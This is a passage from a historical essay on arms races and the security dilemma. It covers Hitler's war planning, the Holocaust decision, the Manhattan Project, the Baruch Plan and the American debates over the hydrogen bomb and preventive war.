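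On 5 November 1937, Hitler explained his plans to his foreign minister and the heads of the armed forces. His adjutant, Colonel Hossbach, wrote a record of the meeting (*Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*, German History in Documents and Images). Hitler hardly mentioned a Soviet threat this time, and thought Japan would probably keep Russia from intervening. He talked mostly about land and food, and said Germany must use force to take what it needed by 1943–45 at the latest. After that, he argued, other countries' rearmament would reduce Germany's relative strength, its weapons would become obsolete, and he and his movement would be ageing.

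He also said the world expected a German attack and was adding to its defences every year. His deadline therefore came partly from the alarm he had caused. If France fell into civil war or was tied down in a war with Italy, he wanted to attack Czechoslovakia sooner, perhaps in 1938. War Minister Blomberg and General Fritsch, the army's commander, warned repeatedly against making enemies of Britain and France, and both had lost their posts by early February.

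### The plan as Hillgruber reconstructed it

Hillgruber (1966), in *Der Faktor Amerika in Hitlers Strategie 1938-1941*, pieced together a staged plan from Hitler's writings and private remarks:

1. Germany would rearm and expand in central Europe, by threats where possible and otherwise by short wars against single opponents.
2. It would defeat France and then conquer European Russia.
3. It would add African colonies, Atlantic bases and a strong navy, and so become one of four world powers, with the British Empire, Japan and the United States.
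4. The next generation would fight the decisive war against the United States, whose power Hitler expected to peak around 1980.

Hitler concluded from the First World War that Germany would lose a long war against enemies who had more industry and controlled the sea. He therefore wanted to avoid such a war until he held enough territory to withstand a blockade.

The plan depended on Britain accepting German control of the continent in return for keeping its empire and its dominance at sea. Hitler thought the United States would stay out if Britain did, but his ambassador in Washington warned in December 1937 that the Americans would support Britain in any conflict that threatened its survival.

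### How the stages ran together

Hitler's early steps succeeded. He sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed to let him take the Sudetenland, the Czech border region where most of the people were German. In March 1939 he occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and Britain responded by promising to defend Poland. He still thought Britain would probably stay out of a war over Poland. On 25 August, after Italy declined to fight and Britain signed an alliance with Poland, he called off an attack set for the next day. He attacked on 1 September anyway, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

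Germany was now at war with the one power the plan required it to avoid, and its navy was still weak. Hitler told his army leaders in late September that time was working against Germany. German military economists thought American industry could far outproduce every other country's after a year to eighteen months of preparation. Hitler wanted to attack France that autumn, before the United States could intervene.

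Germany attacked France in May 1940 and defeated it in six weeks. Hitler had begun building a large fleet for the plan's last stage in January 1939 and had halted the work when war broke out. He was now so sure Britain would make peace that he approved resuming it. But Churchill refused to negotiate, and Roosevelt decided to supply Britain. By the end of July, Hitler expected the United States to enter the war eventually.

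Hitler had always wanted to settle with Britain first and conquer Russia afterwards. Now he hoped that defeating the Soviet Union would force Britain to settle, by removing its last possible ally on the continent and freeing Japan to threaten the Americans in the Pacific. In December 1940 he told General Jodl that Germany must solve all its continental problems in 1941, because the United States would be able to intervene from 1942. He allowed three or four months to defeat the Soviet Union. He planned for German forces to advance into the Middle East, take Gibraltar and set up bases in north-west Africa in autumn 1941.

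Hitler thought American intervention was almost certain by 1942, so by the earlier calculation about staged plans, he had little reason to wait. He therefore packed years of conquest into one. But each of his earlier successes had made that intervention more likely, because Britain and Roosevelt would not accept a Germany that controlled the continent.

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. By mid-July Hitler thought the campaign was nearly won, and he proposed to the Japanese ambassador that Germany and Japan together destroy both the Soviet Union and the United States. But he told his navy to ignore American provocations in the Atlantic, because he wanted to keep the United States out of the war for another month or two.

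By November the offensive had stalled. On 11 December, four days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Hitler declared war on the United States. Hillgruber thinks the declaration was a gesture to hide Hitler's loss of control rather than a free decision. Still, Hitler preferred that the United States fight in two oceans rather than settle with Japan and be free to concentrate on Europe. In January he admitted to the Japanese ambassador that he did not yet know how to defeat the United States.

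### Was there a plan at all?

Historians have long disagreed about how much Hitler planned. Library of Social Science's *Hitler's Master Plan* lists Hillgruber, Klaus Hildebrand and Eberhard Jäckel among those who think he largely planned the course of events, and says Tim Mason, Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat put more weight on the pressures around him. Broszat treated living space largely as a slogan that held the Nazi movement together. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler mostly took chances as they came, and that the 1937 meeting was a manoeuvre in domestic politics.

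The Hossbach record is a poor timetable. The Mediterranean war that Hitler expected never came, and he said nothing about conquering Russia at the meeting it describes. Hillgruber admits that the relevant passages in *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's first book, are not always clear.

But Hitler's treatment of the navy is hard to explain unless he had some order of stages in mind. He began building a large fleet when he expected peace with Britain, stopped when war came, and approved a new start when he thought the war was won. In autumn 1941, he was still telling his dinner guests and the Italian foreign minister that a later generation would deal with America. The evidence suggests that he had a fairly stable order of aims but no fixed dates, and improvised the means.

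### Did the arms race force war in 1939?

In an interview, Rees and the economic historian Adam Tooze discuss why Hitler went to war before his forces were ready. Tooze explains that the programme of 1933 gave Germany about four years to build a defensive army before it built an offensive one. The regime soon enlarged the programme and shortened its schedule. By 1936, the army's plans were so large that one armaments expert asked whether Germany would eventually slow down, stop or go to war. In autumn 1938, the government planned an air force of 20,000 aircraft. Tooze estimates that rearmament on this scale would have taken about a third of national output in peacetime.

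Germany's economy could not sustain its rearmament, and early in 1939 the country had to cut back just as British rearmament accelerated. Tooze thinks German leaders saw bad odds in 1939 but rightly expected worse ones in 1940–42. Hitler had also come to believe that the supposed Jewish conspiracy was centred in Washington and on Wall Street, so he saw American industry as backing Britain and France. In Tooze's view, he knowingly gambled on quick victories that would give him time to build a navy and air force for the larger war. On this reading the attack was preventive, although Hitler's government wanted conquest in any case.

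The historian Joseph Maiolo likewise describes Hitler as facing a shrinking lead in the arms race, according to HistoryNet's account of his work. A contributor to an ISSF roundtable on Maiolo's book objects that the book's own evidence suggests the opposite. In 1938–39, Nazi leaders hoped to delay war with the West for a few years, and Göring, the head of the air force, expected Germany's lead to be greater by then. If so, Germany's position was still improving, and Hitler fought because the confrontation had gone too far for him to back down easily.

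The objection is strong. Hitler's deadline of 1943–45 also implies that he would have liked more time, and his hesitation on 25 August suggests that he wanted a war with Poland alone. Tooze's argument about a closing window better explains why he risked a larger war and why he hurried once he was in one.

Mason argued that the pressure for war came from inside Germany. In his account, rearmament had produced shortages of labour, food and foreign currency, and the regime turned to war and plunder because it was too afraid of its workers to cut their living standards. Richard Overy replied that these problems were manageable and that there was little sign they had driven Hitler's decision. Overy thought Hitler was preparing for a great war in the mid-1940s and misjudged Britain in 1939.

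Overy seems right that fear of the workers was not decisive. Mason has some support in the Hossbach record, where Hitler warned that a food crisis could mark the regime's decline. But Hitler could have eased these shortages by rearming more slowly, and he rejected that option outright in his 1936 memorandum.

### The decision to murder the Jews of Europe

In January 1939, Hitler told the Reichstag that if Jewish financiers brought about another world war, the result would be "the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe". German units began shooting Soviet Jews in large numbers soon after the invasion of June 1941. By early 1942, the regime was organising the murder of every Jew it could reach.

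Browning (2005) writes that historians largely agree the Holocaust resulted from a series of decisions rather than a single one. He places the turning points in midsummer and October 1941, when Germany seemed to be winning. In *The importance of October '41* (Rees and Browning), he explains that Hitler then thought he could do more or less as he liked without worrying about military complications, while subordinates were already showing that they were ready to kill. That autumn the regime began deporting German Jews, banned Jewish emigration and started building the death camp at Belzec.

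Gerlach (1998), in *The Wannsee Conference, the Fate of German Jews, and Hitler's Decision*, argues that Hitler announced his decision in principle to kill all the Jews on 12 December 1941. Hitler spoke to about fifty party leaders in his private rooms that day, according to a newspaper account on PHDN. He had declared war on the United States the day before, so the "world war" he had spoken of in his 1939 threat had begun. Brayard, in *To Be Exterminated as Partisans*, writes that most historians now place the decision at the end of 1941, probably in December. Ian Kershaw sees several authorisations between summer and winter, with officials competing to carry out what they took to be Hitler's wishes.

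The work at Belzec is hard to reconcile with a first decision in December, unless the camp was originally meant only for Jews from the surrounding region. Hitler may instead have confirmed and extended a policy that month that was already under way.

The dispute matters for the theory because Browning thinks victory removed Hitler's remaining caution, whereas if Hitler decided in December, he did so as the imagined enemy seemed to be closing in. On 18 December, after a meeting with Hitler, Himmler noted that the Jews were to be exterminated "as partisans", as if murder were self-defence. This was not a security dilemma, because the victims had not armed against Germany and no promise or concession from them could have made Hitler feel safe.

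### Why restraint did not reassure him

The 1930s are the standard case for the deterrence model. Hitler told the 1937 meeting that Britain had almost certainly written off the Czechs, and he treated this as an opportunity. The Munich agreement gave him the Czech border fortifications and made Germany safer from attack. Tooze says Hitler regretted not having fought. Within six months of Munich, Hitler had taken the rest of the Czech lands. The Holocaust History Project's *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 2, p. 279* reproduces evidence from the Nuremberg trial in which he tells his commanders that Germany cannot solve its economic problems without invading other states.

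It is harder to tell whether Hitler sincerely believed in the mortal danger. Tooze thinks he did, at least in the danger from a supposed Jewish conspiracy. But Hitler stressed the Soviet threat when he wanted more money for arms and barely mentioned it when he discussed whom to attack. He could have believed in the danger and still exaggerated it when that was useful. The answer made little practical difference to his neighbours, since he wanted their land in either case.

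Firmness did not stop Hitler in 1939. He attacked Poland despite the British guarantee, and American support for Britain made him hurry. Defenders of the deterrence model reply that the firmness came too late. There is some support for this, because his generals objected in 1937 and an earlier threat from Britain and France would have strengthened their case. But Britain and France also held back because they overrated his strength. HistoryNet attributes the decision not to oppose him in the Rhineland to wild overestimates of how many soldiers Germany could raise. Scientists who had fled from him feared what he might do later, so they urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb first.

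## The atomic bomb, 1939–1946

The refugee scientists began to fear a German atomic bomb after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy, and within months physicists in several countries could see that a chain reaction might make a bomb. Germany began research in 1939 but had largely given up on a bomb by the end of 1942. The British and American project continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no prospect of building one.

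### A bomb to deter a bomb

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) warned that a single bomb carried by boat into a port might destroy the whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that a Berlin institute was repeating American experiments. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had drafted most of the letter. The letter asked for little more than a go-between and some money for university laboratories.

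Frisch and Peierls (1940) went much further in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. The two refugee physicists in Birmingham calculated that about a pound of the rare light form of uranium would be enough for a bomb, though the true figure is many times larger. They had no information about a German bomb, but they reasoned that Germany could be building one, since the theory was all in print, and that Britain would find it hard to tell. They argued that no shelter would protect a city and that the best reply would be the threat of a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take months at best, and a country that waited for proof would start too late, so they wanted production to begin at once, even if Britain did not intend to attack with the bomb. They thought it might be unsuitable for British use because the radioactivity would kill so many civilians.

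This argument depends only on a German bomb being possible. A German physicist could have written the same memorandum about Britain. Frisch and Peierls asked for strict secrecy because even a rumour might start a German physicist thinking along the same lines. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the 1941 report of the British committee that took up their idea significantly influenced the American programme.

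In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due to be ready. He had no intelligence about Germany and was assuming that its scientists were as able as his own and had drawn the same conclusions. His fear seems to have been sincere, though it also supported his request to speed up the work.

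The same fear brought people with moral doubts into work on the bomb. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in Liverpool whose wife was trapped in Poland. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes his later explanation that he had convinced himself only an Allied bomb, and the threat to retaliate with it, could stop Germany from using one. He never imagined that the Allies would drop theirs, even on Germany.

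### What Germany was doing

About one hundred German scientists worked on uranium, in groups scattered over several cities, according to The New York Review of Books. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The Germans worked mainly on reactors and never got one to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942.

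In 1942 the United States and Germany, knowing much the same physics, each had to decide whether to move from research to production. The Americans went ahead, partly for fear of Germany. German scientists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, as Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains, and Germany spent the money on rockets instead. The Germans also thought that nobody else was likely to succeed, so they had no fear of a rival to push them into production.

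The British later interned ten of these scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the scientists heard the news of Hiroshima there. The scientists had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Once they got over their disbelief, they made up a story that they had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. The Federation of American Scientists gives a version of this story as fact, but the scientists' shock at the news makes it hard to believe.

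British intelligence had a spy in German scientific publishing and could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he wrote that while there was any definite doubt, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

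The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out whether Germany was close to having a bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have been fully satisfied until the spring of 1945, when the team held the German scientists and their materials.

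Groves's caution fits the earlier formula for how much trust restraint requires. If facing a German bomb without having one's own was a hundred times worse than building one needlessly, it made sense to continue until one was about 99% sure that there was no German bomb. British agents could only report that they saw no sign of a large programme, which is good evidence but rarely enough to make one 99% sure. Others at the top were less worried than Groves. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race. When he briefed some of them again in June, thirteen months before the first test, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

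### Why the work went on

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of men a day fighting Germany. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

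His departure was probably less simple than that. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed Rotblat out. They had quarrelled with Groves over French scientists who wanted to visit their old chief, a Communist, in Paris, and it suited them to remove everyone who was not British from their mission. The dinner also cannot have decided the matter by itself, because Rotblat stayed for another eight months. He later said that until then he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. The remark is plausible, since Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge.

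Hardly anyone followed Rotblat in leaving the project, though many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. Some told him that they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, others that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral qualms. The CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few questioned the work, since everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

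Most of the organised objections came from Chicago, where the main work was over and people had time to think. In June 1945 a committee there led by James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. It said a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many nations, in a desert or on a barren island. Days later, four scientific advisers reported to the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They were Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

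In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed public terms of surrender. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. According to Hillaby's (1956) review of Compton's memoir, Szilard had been ready to drop an atomic bomb on Germany as a lesser evil than a Nazi victory. He favored restraint again once he no longer feared Germany, but he could not stop the project he had helped to start.

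The war with Japan is the simplest explanation for this. American planners were discussing Japanese targets by May 1943, when a policy committee favoured the fleet at Truk in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Officials at that level had never seen the bomb purely as a deterrent. Momentum also played a part, because the project cost about $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official who became secretary of state that July, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it produced nothing. Szilard recalled that Byrnes also hoped the bomb would make Russia easier to manage in eastern Europe. The historian Gar Alperovitz argues that this advantage over Russia was the main reason for dropping the bomb, while Barton Bernstein, another historian, treats it as a bonus.

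Bernstein's view is more convincing. The United States had already burned much of Tokyo with ordinary bombs in March 1945, killing roughly 100,000 people, and was very unlikely to shelve a weapon that might end the war. The restraint over killing civilians that Frisch and Peierls had expected of Britain had mostly gone by then, for reasons that had little to do with a German bomb. Momentum helps explain why nobody in authority reconsidered once Germany was no longer a rival. Concern about the Soviet Union did more to shape what the Allies told Stalin and what they offered him after the war.

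### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

The project also produced a rare explicit comparison between a rival's victory and a disaster for everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that Oppenheimer took a train that summer to consult Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. (Nautilus puts the visit in July 1943, which fits less well with the Berkeley meeting.)

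The novelist Pearl Buck published an account of it in 1959, based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the main passages. Compton told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had proved greater than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work continued.

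We can work out what such a limit implies. Going ahead is worth the risk if

$$r < d \cdot e$$

where $r$ is the chance of disaster, $d$ is how much going ahead reduces the rival's chance of winning, and $e$ is enmity, or how bad the rival's victory would be as a fraction of the disaster. Suppose the bomb reduced Germany's chance of winning by one percentage point. A limit of three in a million then means that a Nazi victory was only 0.0003 times as bad as the end of the world. Someone who put it at 0.1 would have accepted a risk of one in a thousand. By the first test, on 16 July 1945, Germany had surrendered and $d$ was zero, so fear of a Nazi victory could no longer justify any risk at all.

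The number is doubtful. Buck gave it in her own words, not as a quotation. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which makes it unclear how much of the interview took place. As Wiescher and Langanke recount the memoir, the two men agreed instead that experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. If that was the standard, the project went ahead without meeting it, because nobody had measured the relevant reactions before the test.

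Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation almost at once. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was calling it impossible.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946 as the Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. The losses were larger at every temperature, though only about 1.6 times as large in the worst case. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of fuel, while the first test bomb contained about six kilograms. They still asked for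 further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the reactions and found fusion even less likely than Teller had assumed.

Bethe was right about the physics, and the calculations had satisfied most of the scientists well before the test. Compton never had to choose between the two disasters, so it is hard to say what he would have done if the calculations had come out worse.

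### Bohr's appeal and the secret that was already out

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had escaped from his occupied country in 1943. At Los Alamos he sometimes talked with Rotblat about the arms race he expected between East and West. In 1944 he took his worry to Churchill, who dismissed it, and to Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic. He wanted them to tell Stalin about the project, without technical details, while they were still allies and before the bomb was ready. He thought an agreement on control would be much harder to reach once one side had the weapon and the other had found out for itself.

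In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. They agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan, and that someone should make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

But Stalin already knew. Soviet spies had reported on the British work in 1941, and he had approved a small programme of his own, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov led from 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was passing details of the bomb's design to the Soviets. The secrecy did little to slow the Soviet Union and gave Stalin evidence that his allies were hiding a weapon from him. In July 1945, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme.

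Stimson, who had overseen the American project, came to hold a view similar to Bohr's that September. He proposed approaching Moscow directly and told Truman that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". The cabinet was divided, and Truman chose to work through the new United Nations.

### The order of stages in the Baruch Plan

A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946. Oppenheimer supplied most of its ideas. The report argued that inspectors could not keep nations honest if each nation ran its own atomic industry, because the same mines and plants serve both power stations and bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. This was an answer to Jervis's problem of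 telling offensive arms from defensive ones, because any nation caught mining uranium for itself would have broken the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for.

The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. He presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal with the stages in nearly the opposite order.

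| | Early stages | Late stages |
|---|---|---|
| American plan | Survey of uranium everywhere, inspection, international control of mines and plants | The United States stops making bombs and gives up those it has |
| Soviet plan | A ban on atomic weapons, with existing ones destroyed within three months | Arrangements for checking compliance |

Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have to halt its own programme and open its territory before the United States gave up anything. If the Americans then found a reason to stop, they would still have bombs, while the Soviet Union would have none and foreign inspectors would know where its industry was. The final American step depended on a promise that the United States would have less reason to keep as time went on, which is the commitment problem. Fearon would have the stronger side make this kind of concession early, but Baruch's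 plan left it until last. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, while the talks were going on.

The Soviet order had the same fault, except that the Americans would bear the risk. They would destroy their bombs and then have to hope that a closed dictatorship would let inspectors in. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. News in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made such trust even less likely.

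Jervis's remedy of breaking a large exchange into small ones was difficult to apply here because each side's main concession was hard to divide. The Americans could have given up their bombs a few at a time, but they would still have known how to make more. The Soviet Union could not have taken back the information once inspectors had mapped its industry.

### Could any plan have worked?

Stalin continued the Soviet bomb program during the talks. Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Within a week, the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. According to Houghton, American intelligence had estimated that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, so officials who let the talks fail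 believed they had much more time than they did.

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice. Stalin saw the weapon as a matter of power as well as safety, and he was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors on any terms. Those who see a missed chance, including the historian Martin Sherwin, emphasize that in 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies, the bomb had not yet killed anyone, and the Soviet programme was small.

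Holloway's case seems very strong for 1946. By then each government was right about the other, because the Soviet Union was building a bomb and the United States intended to keep its own until it was satisfied. The case is less certain for 1944. Bohr's proposal would probably have failed too, but trying it would have risked almost nothing, because it meant telling Stalin something he already knew.

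## The hydrogen bomb, the preventive-war debate and the single nuclear war plan, 1945–1962

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 came years earlier than American officials had expected. The United States still had far more bombs and bombers, but its lead was bound to shrink. In January 1950 President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, refused to attack the Soviet Union while the lead lasted. But in 1960 Eisenhower approved a war plan under which the United States could use more than 3,200 nuclear weapons in a single operation, possibly before the Soviet Union had fired any.

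### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release energy. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so in principle the bomb's power has no limit. In 1949 nobody had a design that worked. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to find one.

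The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met at the end of October. None of the eight members present would endorse a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, although they thought it would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. The same report recommended faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and a study of how to make more bomb fuel. But the members thought a hydrogen bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it against military targets alone.

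Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that nobody should ever build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that an American programme would not stop the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be just as effective for retaliation as a hydrogen bomb.

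The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". In a minority annex, they proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. Inspection had been a main obstacle to the Baruch Plan, but this pledge might not need it. The whole committee agreed that the only way to know whether a design worked was to explode it, and Fermi and Rabi thought that instruments outside the testing country would very probably detect a test.

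The five commissioners then split three to two against the bomb. Lilienthal (1949), now the commission's chairman, sent Truman the reasons on each side in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. He thought the bomb would add nothing to American strength and would convince much of the world that the United States had resigned itself to war. The two dissenters, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the bomb if that failed.

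### The case for building it

In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, told the secretary of defence that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to have it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to Truman in favour of a crash effort, arguing that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first.

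The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the United States would lose by holding back while the Soviet Union raced, which is $L$ in the earlier formula for how much trust restraint requires. The advisers thought $L$ was small because the United States could already destroy Soviet cities. Dean and McMahon thought it was very large, partly because a Soviet monopoly would frighten America's allies in Europe.

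They also disagreed about whether the United States could change its mind later. Henry Smyth, one of the three commissioners in the majority, wrote that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, replied that if the United States renounced the bomb and then resumed work on it during a crisis, others might see this as a sign of hostile intent. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe the renunciation. Smyth is right that laboratories can start work at any time, but Strauss is right that the United States would be most likely to do so during a crisis, when the announcement would cause the most alarm.

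Few people took part in this argument. Truman wanted to keep even the existence of the question secret. A senator mentioned it on television on 1 November, but no newspaper followed it up for nearly three weeks, according to the New York Review of Books. Most of the people Truman consulted did not know how powerful existing American bombs were or might become, so they could hardly judge whether a bigger one was necessary.

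On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme after a meeting of a few minutes. According to a State Department official who was there, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he said the United States had no choice. Nobody had tried the approach to Moscow that Dean, Strauss, Fermi and Rabi had all recommended in some form. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, did not see how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

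### How safe would waiting have been?

Americans were right to fear a Soviet hydrogen bomb. A Soviet team that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on one since 1948. Sakharov, who later became a leading critic of the Soviet government and had little reason to defend it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would not have stopped if the Americans had. He wrote that Stalin and his officials would have seen American restraint either as a trick to make them drop their guard or as a sign of foolishness and weakness to exploit as fast as possible.

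This is strong evidence against the advisers' hope of setting an example, but it has no bearing on their other argument, that the United States could safely come second. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, returned to the question in the 1970s in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that the advisers had been basically correct.

The dates support him. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision. The Soviet Union tested a smaller device, which got only part of its energy from fusion, in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the United States had done nothing until August 1953 and then taken the same 33 months, it would have had its own hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, it would have had more than a thousand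 atomic bombs. The largest type, tested in November 1952, was over thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and somewhat more powerful than the Soviet device of August 1953.

The gap looks more certain in hindsight than it was. The design everyone had in mind in 1949 did not work, and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better one only in early 1951. Had the United States started later, it might have been less lucky. Strauss also thought the Soviet work might already be nearly complete. But the commissioners told Truman that they expected to detect a first Soviet test, so he could have prepared quietly and waited for one. Given what he knew, waiting would have been a modest risk. The advisers who favoured the bomb treated coming second as a disaster, but they did not explain how the Soviet Union could have profited from a lead of a year or two over a country that could still destroy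 its cities.

### Proposals to attack first

A few Americans wanted to strike before the Soviet Union could build up an atomic force. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces the idea to airmen's belief that no defence could stop bombers in the air, so a country had to destroy them on the ground. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could attack before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked the recommendation for Truman to consider and left the decision to him.

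In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the chief of the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

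Preventive war was a less marginal idea than these public rebukes suggest. "A Wasting Asset", the historian Marc Trachtenberg's article on the years 1949 to 1954, argues that senior officials took it quite seriously, and an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable lists this argument among his main contributions. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, who followed the debate up to 1955, also found that it reached well beyond a few generals.

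Eisenhower considered preventive war. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet thermonuclear test, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of an endless arms race might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Powell gave this same cost as a separate reason for war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the government consider provoking a war before the Soviet threat grew too large. By the end of that year Eisenhower had approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

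### Why the United States did not attack

At first the United States did not have the means for a preventive war. It had about 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied an attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, the committee concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind the government. Soviet troops could meanwhile overrun much of western Europe. Until 1949, American officials also thought they had plenty of time.

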